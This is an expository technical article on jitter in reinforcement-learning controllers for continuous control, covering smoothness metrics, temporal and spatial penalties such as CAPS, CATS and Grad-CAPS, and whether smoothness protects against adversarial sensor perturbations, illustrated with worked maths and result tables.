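# Action smoothness in reinforcement learning for continuous control, and whether it protects against adversarial observations

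## What makes a learned controller jitter, and how smoothness is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the controller receives an observation, such as the joint angles and speeds of a robot arm, and outputs an action. The environment, usually a simulator during training, returns a reward (a single number) and the next observation. In continuous control an action is a vector of real numbers, such as four motor commands for a drone. The policy, also called the actor, is the function from observations to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Algorithms usually count later rewards for less, so they maximize $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1.

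Most algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state is the machine's true condition, as distinct from the observation, which is what the sensors measure of it. Four algorithms recur in the literature on smooth control. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), its successor Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) all shift the policy's action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate fastest. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead samples actions at random around the policy's current choice, makes those that turn out better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy may move in one update.

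Controllers trained with reinforcement learning often send commands that swing rapidly back and forth while the machine's state hardly changes. Chen, Tang and colleagues call this action oscillation in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021). Their examples are a Pong agent that wins while needlessly shaking its bat up and down, and a simulated car that keeps switching between lane-change and speed commands on an open road. On real hardware, oscillation wears out actuators and wastes power, and on one racing drone it overheated the motors.

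Researchers have proposed many ways to smooth such controllers. A smooth policy reacts little to small changes in its input, which suggests that smoothing could also limit the effect of an adversary who slightly falsifies the sensor readings. Judging whether it does requires knowing where the jitter comes from and what exactly "smooth" means.

### Why training produces oscillation

The usual training objective does not penalize jitter. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Train your Quadrotor* that reinforcement learning does not typically optimize for stability. Two controllers that move an arm along the same path earn the same return, even if one sends steady commands and the other sends jittery ones. Chen and colleagues observe that most evaluations record only the return, so the reported results don't show the difference either.

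Indifference to jitter doesn't yet explain why training should end up there. Part of the answer is that violent switching can be the best policy. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trace this to a classical result in optimal control. Take a machine whose state changes as $\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a$, with a single action $a$ between −1 and 1, and suppose the aim is to maximize the total of a state reward $r(s)$ minus an action cost $c(a)$. Pontryagin's maximum principle then says that the optimal action at every moment maximizes

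$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{T}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big),$$

where $p$ measures how much a small change in the state is worth for the rest of the episode. If actions cost nothing, $a$ appears only in the term $p^{T}g(s)\,a$. That is a straight line in $a$, and a straight line over an interval peaks at one end. So the optimal controller uses full force one way or the other and switches whenever $p^{T}g(s)$ changes sign: "bang-bang" control. A cost of $|a|$ adds a third setting, zero. With a cost of $a^2$ the best action is $p^{T}g(s)/2$, cut off at the limits, and it varies continuously.

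A well-trained controller can still jitter, because many standard benchmarks do not penalize large actions. Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian policy with one that could choose only the minimum or maximum value for each action, and trained it with PPO, SAC and two other algorithms on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. It generally did as well as the Gaussian policy. On several tasks, most clearly the finger, walker and quadruped, the Gaussian policies also moved to the extremes, even though they could use the whole range. The cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a hinged pole, does penalize large actions. The Gaussian policy there used full force to swing the pole up and near-zero commands to hold it upright, while the policy limited to extremes kept incurring the penalty.

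Besides extreme actions, the learning process itself causes some jitter. Training has to add random noise to the actions to explore. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) argue that some of this high-frequency noise happens to earn high rewards, and that the algorithm then fits the policy to it.

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, blame the critic. The policy chases the action at which $Q(s,a)$ peaks, so what matters is how far that peak moves when the state changes a little. With one state variable and one action, the peak moves at the rate

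$$\frac{da^*}{ds} = -\frac{\partial^2 Q/\partial s\,\partial a}{\partial^2 Q/\partial a^2}.$$

The denominator is the curvature of the critic at its peak. Where the critic is nearly flat in the action, a tiny change in state moves the best action a long way. The formula applies only where the critic has a proper peak strictly inside the action range. Lee and colleagues say that bounded actions rarely reach their limits in practice, which is hard to reconcile with the histograms from Seyde's group. Lee and colleagues also found that ordinary critics met their curvature condition in only 14 to 47 percent of visited states. The critic's shape is therefore a plausible cause of jitter in the middle of the action range, and the bang-bang argument covers jitter at the limits, but neither explains all of it.

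The last factor is how often the policy issues commands. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks allowed to issue commands much faster than the machine can respond seemed more prone to learn non-smooth behavior. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) measured the effect on hardware in *Tune to Learn*. They trained reaching policies for a real robot arm at four control rates and counted a run as a jitter failure if joint speeds were still fluctuating by more than 0.04 radians per second in the last two seconds. The exact threshold mattered little, because the median fluctuation was 0.001 radians per second in settled runs and 0.675 in jittering ones. Failures fell from 21.8 percent at 100 commands per second to 5.0 percent at 10, with the sharpest drop between 50 and 20. They attribute this to slower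 commands giving the joints time to settle before the policy reacts again.

### A controller with one number to get right

Mysore and colleagues built a simple control problem without the noise, inertia or delay of real machines, so none of these can explain jitter in the learned controller. A point at position $c_t$ has to follow a goal $g_t$. The controller observes the error $e_t = g_t - c_t$, and its action moves the point directly, $c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t$. The ideal policy is $a_t = e_t$, which removes the whole error in one step.

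The trained controllers did not find it. TD3 learned something close to a binary step, pushing hard one way for positive errors and hard the other way for negative ones. The other algorithms tested behaved similarly.

Suppose the goal stays still, the error starts at 0.3, and such a policy always pushes by exactly 1 in the direction of the error. The first push overshoots and leaves an error of −0.7, the second brings it back to 0.3, and the cycle repeats forever. The ideal policy would remove the error in one step.

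It helps to put a family of policies between the two. Let $a_t = k\,e_t$, so that $k$ is the steepness of the policy. With a fixed goal the error then follows

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

When $k$ is below 1, the error shrinks steadily without changing sign, and at $k=1$ it vanishes in one step. Between 1 and 2, the error still shrinks but changes sign at every step; at $k=1.9$, each step shrinks it by only a tenth. Above 2, the swings grow until the action hits its limit, and the result looks much like the binary policy. Steepness alone can therefore make a system oscillate, even without noise.

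The binary policy tracks worse than the linear one, so bang-bang optimality can't explain the behavior here. Mysore and colleagues suggest that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local optimum, which training fails to leave because no small adjustment improves the policy. When they added CAPS, a penalty on differences between actions, the learned policy came much closer to the ideal line.

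### Two kinds of smoothness

In the toy problem one slope describes the whole policy. A real policy $\pi$ takes many inputs and produces several outputs, and it can be steep in some directions and flat in others. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|\pi(o) - \pi(o')\| \le L\,\|o - o'\|$$

holds for every pair of observations $o$ and $o'$: the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere. If the inequality has to hold only near one observation, $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant there. The Jacobian $J(o)$ collects the slopes at one point in a matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of action $i$ with respect to observation $j$. The norm of this matrix, meaning the most by which it can stretch any small input change, is the local Lipschitz constant. *LipsNet*, a paper that introduced a network architecture of the same name, puts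 fluctuating actions down to actor networks whose Lipschitz constant is too high.

A controller's observations change only through its machine's motion and sensor error, but the Lipschitz constant also covers many changes that never occur in operation. Smoothness is therefore defined in two ways. A policy has temporal smoothness if its actions change little from one time step to the next along its own trajectories, and spatial smoothness if its actions change little when the observation shifts slightly in any direction.

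Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two relate. Let the observation be the true state plus noise, $o_t = s_t + \eta_t$. By the chain rule, the action changes at the rate

$$\frac{da_t}{dt} = J(o_t)\frac{ds_t}{dt} + J(o_t)\frac{d\eta_t}{dt}.$$

The first part comes from the motion of the state and the second from the noise. Nobody knows in advance which way the noise will point, so the best available bound on the second part uses the full norm of the Jacobian:

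$$\left\|\frac{da_t}{dt}\right\| \le \left\|J(o_t)\frac{ds_t}{dt}\right\| + \|J(o_t)\|\,\left\|\frac{d\eta_t}{dt}\right\|.$$

Temporal smoothness keeps the first term small, and spatial smoothness keeps the second small. A small Jacobian norm limits both, because a policy whose actions change little in every input direction also changes little along the path it follows. However, such a policy may also respond too weakly in directions where a sharp response would have earned reward.

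Suppose a policy has one action and two inputs, with slopes 0.1 and 10. While the machine moves only along the first input, at one unit per second, the action changes by 0.1 per second and looks smooth. If noise then changes the second input at the same rate, the action changes about 100 times faster, although the policy is the same and the machine's path has not yet changed. In a noiseless simulator, no test of the action signal along this path would reveal the policy's sensitivity to the second input.

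Sensor noise has no true rate of change, since each reading brings a fresh error, so in discrete time the derivatives become differences between consecutive steps. Doubling the control rate roughly halves how far the state moves per step, but independent sensor errors differ by as much as before. The noise term therefore dominates at high rates, which is another reason fast control is delicate. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names observation noise and the non-smoothness of the policy as the two fundamental causes of fluctuating actions, which fits the noise term, where the two are multiplied together.

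### The smoothness score

Chen and colleagues stress that constraining a policy's Jacobian does not guarantee that the motors receive a smooth signal. In the closed loop of controller and machine, a policy with a moderate Jacobian can still produce swinging actions if the state swings.

Where the actions form a short list, Chen and colleagues simply count the share of steps at which the action differs from the one before. For continuous actions that share would nearly always be 100 percent. Most of the literature instead uses a score from Mysore and colleagues. It starts from the Fourier transform of the recorded action signal, which splits the signal into sine waves:

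$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i.$$

Here $M_i$ is the amplitude of the component at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of components and $f_s$ is the sampling frequency. A lower value means a smoother signal. Earlier work looked for tall peaks at high frequencies, but signals from neural networks often spread their energy over the whole spectrum without a clear peak, so Mysore and colleagues weighted every component by its frequency.

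An action signal sampled 100 times a second for two seconds has 200 samples and $n = 100$ frequency components, up to 50 Hz, the highest frequency the sampling can resolve. A 1 Hz sine wave of amplitude 1 has a single nonzero component and scores $2 \times 1 \times 1 / (100 \times 100) = 0.0002$. A 20 Hz wave of the same amplitude scores $2 \times 1 \times 20 / (100 \times 100) = 0.004$, twenty times as much. Each component adds to the score in proportion to its amplitude times its frequency, so a 20 Hz ripple of amplitude 0.05, which is easy to overlook in a plot, scores the same as the 1 Hz wave of amplitude 1.

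The same formula shows why scores from different tasks aren't comparable. Scores scale with the units of the action. They also depend on the movement the task requires, since a running robot, unlike a hovering drone, has to move its legs back and forth. The recording's length and sampling rate also affect the score. If the 1 Hz wave runs for four seconds instead of two, $n$ doubles and the score halves. If a controller sends it at 50 samples a second instead of 100, the two-second score rises fourfold, to 0.0008.

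In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) agree that a good score differs between environments, but describe the score as independent of the control frequency. That is true only of signals that match sample by sample, because the same physical motion sampled at two rates gets different scores. Research groups probably also scale the amplitudes differently. For plain SAC on successive versions of the pendulum task, Mysore and colleagues report a score of about 0.009 and Ahn and colleagues report 0.98, but this does not establish that one group's controllers were a hundred times rougher.

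Even within one task, a smoothness score means little without the return. In the pendulum test of Mysore and colleagues, unmodified DDPG and TD3 scored about 0.048 and 0.044, while SAC and PPO both scored about 0.009. Mysore's group suspects that the built-in randomness of SAC and PPO policies leads to better exploration and so to smoother control. But PPO mostly failed to balance the pendulum, with an average return of −669 against −140 to −153 for the others, so only SAC's result really supports this explanation. Chen's group, working with discrete actions, argues instead that rewarding randomness makes oscillation worse.

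### Three troubles that go by the name of robustness

The "robustness" often promised in papers on smooth control can refer to handling at least three different problems. Random observation noise is unintentional sensor error. With a mismatch between simulator and machine, the observations are correct, but the same action has a different effect on the machine than in the simulator. An adversarial observation perturbation is an error that someone adds to the observation to make the controller fail. It does not change the true state, and its size is limited to a fixed budget $\varepsilon$.

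Engineers already treat sensor noise and simulator mismatch separately. When Christmann and colleagues prepared policies for a real four-legged robot, they randomized sensor errors in the simulator and, independently, the robot's mass, motor gains and ground friction. Mismatch can cause jitter even without sensor noise. Bronars and colleagues saw high-frequency oscillation on their real arm, although its low-level motor controller was stable under smooth commands. The oscillation appeared only when the policy ran in closed loop, and varying the simulator's parameters by 10 percent during training did not remove it.

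The toy problem shows how all three differ. The policy is again $a_t = k\,e_t$, and we compare the ideal $k=1$ with $k=0.5$, which is half as steep and needs several steps to remove an error.

Smoothness helps a great deal if, for example, the real machine moves twice as far per command as the simulator predicted. The error then follows $e_{t+1} = (1-2k)\,e_t$. The policy that was perfect in simulation ($k = 1$) flips the sign of the error at each step without shrinking it, so it oscillates forever, while the gentle policy ($k = 1/2$) removes the error in a single step.

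If every reading has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the tracking error settles into fluctuations of size $\sigma\sqrt{k/(2-k)}$. This is $\sigma$ for the steep policy and about $0.58\,\sigma$ for the gentle one, so smoothness still helps, though less.

Finally, suppose an adversary adds the same false value $\varepsilon$ to every reading. For every $k$ between 0 and 2, the point comes to rest where the falsified error is zero, so the true error is $-\varepsilon$. The gentle policy takes longer to get there but ends with the same error. Once the point has settled, the action stays at zero, which gives the best possible smoothness score even though the attack has succeeded.

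Steepness matters more for other machines. For a pendulum that has to swing up and balance, the best policy on clean observations contains sharp switches. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) describes how a small error in position or speed near such a switch produces a drastically different action. An adversary can search for these switches, while random noise hits them only by chance. The adversary's advantage over random noise grows with the number of sensors. If a policy responds with slope 0.1 to each of 100 readings, and each reading may be off by at most $\varepsilon$, independent errors spread evenly over that range mostly cancel and shift the action by about $0.6\,\varepsilon$. An adversary who pushes all the readings the same way shifts it by $10\,\varepsilon$.

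Results on random noise are therefore weak evidence about attacks, and smooth controllers don't always do better even under random noise. When Seyde and colleagues degraded the sensors of their simulated robots with noise, delays and dropped signals, the on-off controllers held up about as well as the Gaussian ones. The researchers suggest that the robots' inertia smoothed out the jumps in the commands. Penalties on action size and action change made the commands visibly calmer but made the gaits only slightly more robust.

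## Penalties on how fast actions change over time

The commonest remedy for jitter is to charge for it. The designer subtracts from each step's reward a penalty on the change since the previous action:

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\,\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily changes in action are penalized. Xie and colleagues describe such penalties as the prevailing approach for four-legged and humanoid robots that learn in simulation and then run on hardware. The learning algorithm stays the same, but the observation has to include earlier actions. This is because the reward for an action in a given state also depends on the action before it, and a critic without that earlier action as input cannot predict the difference. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore append the last three actions to the state.

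### The detour through the critic

In DDPG and TD3, the policy is trained using the critic's gradient, so a penalty in the reward affects the policy only through the critic's training targets. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen point out in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions* that the critic needs many experiences to learn how future penalties depend on states and actions. It may never learn this well, in which case the policy does not become properly smooth. The policy has to learn the task itself through the critic, because nobody can compute in advance how an action affects later rewards. The difference between two successive actions is much simpler to compute and requires only the policy network.

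PPO learns smoothness just as indirectly, because training can reinforce smooth behavior only after exploration noise happens to produce it. The noise also makes the actions jittery. If the policy has the same mean action at two successive steps and adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, the expected squared change is $2\sigma^2$ per motor, so even a perfectly steady policy is penalized throughout training.

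The weight is also hard to set. Xie and colleagues observe that designers keep the penalty small to avoid harming task performance, and that on difficult tasks the other reward terms can then outweigh it. De Cooman and colleagues tried several weights on a simulated highway with traffic. Reward penalties made the driving smoother, but performance deteriorated as the weight grew. A smoothness term in the policy's loss also made the driving smoother, without that decline over the range they tested. The comparison is not quite equal, because they applied the loss term only after a third of the training but the reward penalty from the start.

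Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward whenever a simulated car's action differed from the previous one. This reduced oscillation on a two-way road for all three algorithms they tried, but it was counterproductive at an intersection, where rewards are sparse (they arrive only rarely). Ahn and colleagues cite this result among reports that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse. Chen's group conjectures that the penalty distorts the original reward and traps the policy in a poor local optimum. That would explain a lower return, but it is less clear why it would cause more switching, since a policy that earns hardly any task reward could avoid the whole penalty by repeating one action. The experiment also covers only one sparse-reward task, with a short list of discrete actions, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

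### CAPS and one training update

CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which appeared earlier as the cure for the one-number controller, moves the penalty from the reward into the objective of the policy. Mysore and colleagues maximize

$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T L_T - \lambda_S L_S,$$

$$L_T = \|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\|, \qquad L_S = \|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t)\|.$$

The objective $J$ is what the underlying algorithm already maximizes, such as the critic's estimate. The temporal term $L_T$ compares the policy's actions in two consecutive states. The spatial term $L_S$ compares its action in a state with its action in a randomly shifted copy $\bar{s}_t$, so it belongs with the other penalties on action differences between similar states.

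One update of TD3 with the temporal term goes as follows. The algorithm draws a batch of past transitions from its replay buffer, a store of everything the controller has experienced. Each transition contains a state $s_t$, the action taken, the reward and the next state $s_{t+1}$. The critic trains on the batch exactly as before, with no smoothness penalty anywhere in its targets. Then the current policy computes an action for $s_t$ and another for $s_{t+1}$. The action stored in the buffer plays no part in the penalty. With a squared distance, which many later versions use, the gradient of the temporal term with respect to the network's weights $\theta$ is

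$$\nabla_\theta L_T = 2\,\big(\nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t+1}) - \nabla_\theta \pi(s_t)\big)^{T}\big(\pi(s_{t+1}) - \pi(s_t)\big).$$

A step against this gradient, which needs only a single transition, pulls the two actions toward each other. The calculation treats both states as fixed data, ignoring that a different action at $s_t$ would have led to a state other than $s_{t+1}$. De Cooman and colleagues expect this mismatch between action and next state to shrink during training as the stored behavior comes to resemble the current policy. They also tested a version that avoids it by using the stored action as a fixed target for the action at $s_{t+1}$. On the simulated four-legged Ant, that version's return was 22 percent lower than plain TD3's, compared with 4 percent lower for the version that recomputes both actions. On the busy highway, though, the stored-action version did slightly better.

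A small calculation shows what $\lambda_T$ does. Suppose there is one action, and the critic's estimate peaks at $b_1$ in the first state and at $b_2$ in the second, falling off on either side as $c$ times the squared distance from the peak. If the network can set the two actions independently, it minimizes

$$c\,(a_1-b_1)^2 + c\,(a_2-b_2)^2 + \lambda_T\,(a_1-a_2)^2.$$

The solution keeps the average of the two actions and shrinks the gap between them:

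$$a_1 - a_2 = \frac{b_1 - b_2}{1 + 2\lambda_T/c}.$$

When $c=1$, a third of the original gap remains with $\lambda_T=1$, and less than a twentieth remains with $\lambda_T=10$. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, $c$ becomes 10, and $\lambda_T=1$ leaves 83 percent of the gap. De Cooman and colleagues therefore recommend normalizing the rewards first. After normalization, one fixed weight worked for all ten of their benchmark tasks.

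The penalty also links each state in an episode to the next, so as $\lambda_T$ grows, all the actions move toward one compromise value. A constant action makes the penalty zero, however badly the machine performs. With the unsquared distance that Mysore's group used, the actions become constant at a lower weight. In the two-state example, this distance subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda_T/c$ from the gap, so the gap closes completely at a finite weight.

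Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) observed this flattening in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained SAC to follow a square wave and a cosine wave. They varied the weight on CAPS's temporal penalty from 0.05 to 3. At low weights the controller tracked the waves better but zigzagged, and at high weights it no longer reproduced their shape. In their main comparison, SAC with CAPS received a reward of −18.6 on the square wave and −20.7 on the cosine wave, compared with −14.3 and −16.6 for SAC without any penalty.

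A fixed weight has another weakness that the two-state example doesn't show. A real network shares weights across states, so changing them to make actions smoother may also lower the critic's estimate. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) writes the combined gradient as $g_R + \lambda g_T$, where $g_R$ comes from the original policy loss and $g_T$ from the temporal term. If $g_R = (1, 0)$ and $g_T = (-0.5, 1)$, then with $\lambda = 2$ the sum is $(0, 2)$, and the update makes no progress on the original loss. With $\lambda = 3$, it makes that loss worse. When the two gradients conflict, DAMPER removes the part of $g_T$ that opposes $g_R$, which leaves $(0, 1)$ here. It then scales the temporal part relative to the length of $g_R$ to keep it from becoming negligible or dominating the update.

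Ko and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step of this kind always lowers the original policy loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the critic stays fixed. But that loss is based only on the critic's estimate of the policy's return, so lowering it does not guarantee a higher actual return. In their TD3 experiments, the measured return on two walking tasks, Hopper and Walker, still fell below that of the unpenalized controller.

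### Ramps, zigzags and higher differences

The temporal term of CAPS makes no distinction between a steady movement and a shaking one. Compare an action that rises steadily, 0, 1, 2, 3, with one that alternates, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both change by 1 at every step, so both pay the same. To separate them, a penalty has to look at how the change itself changes. This is the second difference, $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$. It is zero all along the ramp, while on the zigzag, where the change flips between +1 and −1, it has size 2. Taking differences once more gives the third difference, with size 4 on the zigzag. The squared penalties are then:

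| Action sequence | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady ramp 0, 1, 2, 3, … (per step) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zigzag 0, 1, 0, 1, … (per step) | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Single jump 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (in total) | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The last row shows the price. A controller sometimes has to switch abruptly, and higher differences make even one clean switch more expensive.

Each round of differencing multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave of frequency $f$, sampled at rate $f_s$, by $2\sin(\pi f/f_s)$. At 100 samples per second, this factor is 0.063 for a 1 Hz wave and 1.18 for a 20 Hz wave, so each round shrinks the slow wave about sixteenfold and slightly enlarges the fast one.

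Lee, Cao and colleagues put the second difference into the policy's loss and call the method Grad-CAPS:

$$L = \|(a_t - a_{t-1}) - (a_{t+1} - a_t)\|.$$

They noticed that training can reduce this loss in an unwanted way, by making every change smaller. If each change is at most $K/2$, no second difference can exceed $K$. They therefore divide the loss by the net displacement $a_{t+1} - a_{t-1}$. Changes of +15 and then −10 have a second difference of size 25 and a net displacement of 5, which gives a loss of 5. Changes of +3 and then −2 also give 5. Two changes in the same direction, +10 and then +15, give 5/25, or 0.2. The divided loss depends on the shape of the movement and not on its scale.

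Dividing by the displacement makes the loss grow without bound as the displacement approaches zero, as it does in a perfect zigzag. The final version instead multiplies the loss by $\tanh(1/|a_{t+1}-a_{t-1}|)$, with a small constant added to the displacement. This factor never exceeds 1, but using it sacrifices much of the scale invariance. For a single action limited to the range from −1 to 1, the displacement is at most 2, so the factor only varies between 0.46 and 1. On controllers with that common action range, the loss therefore depends mostly on the plain second difference.

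In the wave experiments, Grad-CAPS scored −14.3 on the square wave and −14.2 on the cosine, matching or beating SAC without a penalty on both. Its tracking stayed about the same over the whole range of penalty weights. Each penalty needs three consecutive states, so the replay buffer has to keep two transitions together. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) combines a second-difference penalty with a spatial one in a method called ASAP.

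Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey go one order further, but in the reward. If $d_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the action, the third difference of the actions is the second difference of these changes, and the reward becomes

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda\,\|d_t - 2d_{t-1} + d_{t-2}\|^2.$$

Ahmed and colleagues call a penalty on the third difference of the actions a jerk penalty, after the mechanical term for the third derivative of position. They trained PPO with penalties on the first, second and third differences and report that the third gave the smoothest control on all four of their benchmark tasks. The test favors the jerk penalty, partly because they measured smoothness by the standard deviation of the third difference, which that penalty reduces. They also gave every penalty the same weight, 0.1, hoping to make the comparison fair. But at equal weights, the third-order penalty on a zigzag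 is 16 times as large as the first-order one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's order from that of its strength. On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, the return fell from 1052 without a penalty to 725 with the jerk penalty, a larger drop than the modest one they describe.

The physical argument for penalizing jerk depends on what the action represents. If the action is a target position, its third difference approximates jerk. If it is a motor torque, as on HalfCheetah, it already corresponds roughly to acceleration, so its first difference matches mechanical jerk more closely than its third.

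### CATS: a temporal penalty alone

Ahn and colleagues simplified CAPS by dropping its spatial term. Their method, CATS (Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness), keeps a squared first-difference penalty in the policy's loss. They dropped the spatial term to protect return, because a spatial penalty also suppresses reactions that the task may need. They also prove that the temporal penalty has a spatial side effect, in response to the objection that temporal smoothness alone does not limit the response to sensor noise.

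Write $\mu(s)$ for the policy's action without exploration noise. The expected temporal penalty is

$$L_T = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mu(s) - \mu(s')\|^2,$$

averaged over the states $s$ that the controller visits and the next states $s'$ that follow them. The spatial quantity compares pairs of states that lead to the same place:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{u,v}\,\|\mu(u) - \mu(v)\|^2.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are drawn independently from the states that could have come just before $s'$. The term $L_S$ is the average squared difference between the actions in states that share a next state. CAPS uses the same symbol for its spatial term, which is a different quantity. The claim is that $L_S \le 2L_T$, as long as these averages are finite.

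The proof formalizes the following intuition. If $u$ and $v$ both lead to $s'$, the penalty pulls both $\mu(u)$ and $\mu(v)$ toward $\mu(s')$, and if both are close to $\mu(s')$, they are close to each other.

1. Reverse the order of drawing. Instead of picking a state and then its successor, pick the next state $s'$ first and then a predecessor $u$. The pairs have the same distribution, so $L_T = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\mathbb{E}_u\|\mu(u)-\mu(s')\|^2$.

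2. For a fixed $s'$, let $m$ be the average of $\mu(u)$ over all its predecessors. Write $\mu(u)-\mu(s')$ as $(\mu(u)-m) + (m-\mu(s'))$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $\mu(u)-m$ does. This leaves
$$\mathbb{E}_u\|\mu(u)-\mu(s')\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_u\|\mu(u)-m\|^2 + \|m-\mu(s')\|^2.$$

3. Two independent draws from the same distribution differ, in mean square, by twice its variance: $\mathbb{E}_{u,v}\|\mu(u)-\mu(v)\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}_u\|\mu(u)-m\|^2$. The first term on the right in step 2 is therefore half of the inner average in $L_S$.

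4. Average over all $s'$:
$$L_T = \tfrac{1}{2}L_S + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\|m-\mu(s')\|^2.$$
The last term cannot be negative, so $L_S \le 2L_T$.

For example, suppose $\mu(s')=0$ and the predecessors' actions are +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Then $L_T = 0.01$. Half of all pairs of predecessors have the same action and half have actions that differ by 0.2, so $L_S = 0.02$, which is exactly the limit.

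The proof holds for any policy and any system, but it doesn't establish how close $u$ and $v$ are, or whether two close states ever share a successor. In a deterministic system where each state has a single possible predecessor, $L_S$ is zero for every policy, however steep, so the bound doesn't limit steepness. To show spatial smoothness, Ahn and colleagues have to assume that nearby states often have overlapping distributions of next states. This overlap has to come from randomness, which in a deterministic simulator means the exploration noise in the actions. Even with plenty of overlap, the result only limits an average, so a few pairs of neighboring states may still receive very different actions.

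Ahn's group tested the idea on recorded data. Exact matches are rare among continuous states, so they looked for transitions from different episodes that ended in nearby states and compared the actions at their starting states. On Hopper with PPO, using groups of four such transitions, the mean squared difference between actions was 0.384 for the unpenalized policy and 0.006 for CATS. The drop agrees with the bound, but a policy whose actions vary less everywhere would also produce a drop. In a more telling test, the researchers widened the overlap by adding random noise to the next state inside the penalty. The policy became less sensitive to observation noise on LunarLander and Pendulum, as the overlap account predicts, but it also received less reward, which is the trade-off CATS was meant to soften.

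### Raising the penalty during training

The other half of CATS is a schedule. After $k$ of $K$ planned training steps the policy's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda\,L_T,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss of the underlying algorithm. The coefficient starts at zero and reaches $\lambda$ at the end. The policy can thus find rewarding behavior first and smooth it afterwards, instead of searching for it under a heavy penalty.

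To isolate the effect of the schedule, Ahn and colleagues trained the same method with a constant coefficient, set to either $\lambda/2$, the average of the rising coefficient, or $\lambda$, its final value. Each cell below gives the mean return and then the smoothness score, where lower is smoother.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Constant λ/2 | Constant λ | Rising to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
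| Ant, PPO | 1411 / 1.464 | 3024 / 0.163 | 2973 / 0.124 | 2973 / 0.127 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2658 / 1.162 | 2784 / 0.266 | 2664 / 0.211 | 3002 / 0.222 |
| Walker, PPO | 3510 / 1.682 | 3777 / 0.459 | 3188 / 0.342 | 4071 / 0.407 |
| Ant, SAC | 3656 / 2.286 | 3129 / 0.532 | 2572 / 0.290 | 4251 / 0.557 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2656 / 1.507 | 2807 / 0.314 | 2893 / 0.262 | 3046 / 0.259 |
| Walker, SAC | 4189 / 1.268 | 4465 / 0.433 | 4362 / 0.398 | 4714 / 0.419 |

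Most of the smoothing comes from the penalty itself, since all three versions are far smoother than the unpenalized policy. The schedule mainly affects the return, which is higher than under both constant coefficients in five of the six rows. However, Ant with SAC is the only row where the 95 percent confidence intervals over ten training runs do not overlap. The scheduled policy in that row is also nearly twice as rough as the one with constant $\lambda$, so part of its advantage may come from smoothing less. The researchers also tuned $\lambda$ for the rising version and reused it for the constant ones.

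With PPO, the schedule also made the policy less sensitive to observation noise. Under noise of up to a quarter of each sensor's normal spread, the policy reacted about 25 percent less on Ant, 19 percent less on Hopper and 4 percent less on Walker than it did with a constant $\lambda/2$.

De Cooman and colleagues had earlier tried a similar schedule with TD3. They kept the penalty weight at zero for the first 60 percent of training, then raised it linearly to 0.4, and compared this schedule with a constant weight of 0.2. The rising weight gave smoother control on nine of ten tasks, but it did not reliably preserve the return. On Hopper, the return was 9.7 percent higher than plain TD3's with the constant weight and 2.5 percent lower with the rising weight. The higher final weight may explain part of this difference. Still, the result suggests that smoothing from the start does not always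 interfere with learning the task.

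## Penalties on how actions differ between similar states

A temporal penalty compares actions only along the path that the machine takes, and CATS limits the response to sensor error only as far as nearby states lead to the same next state. A more direct method picks a second state $\tilde{s}$ close to the visited state $s$ and penalizes the difference between the two actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda_S\,D\big(\pi(s),\pi(\tilde{s})\big).$$

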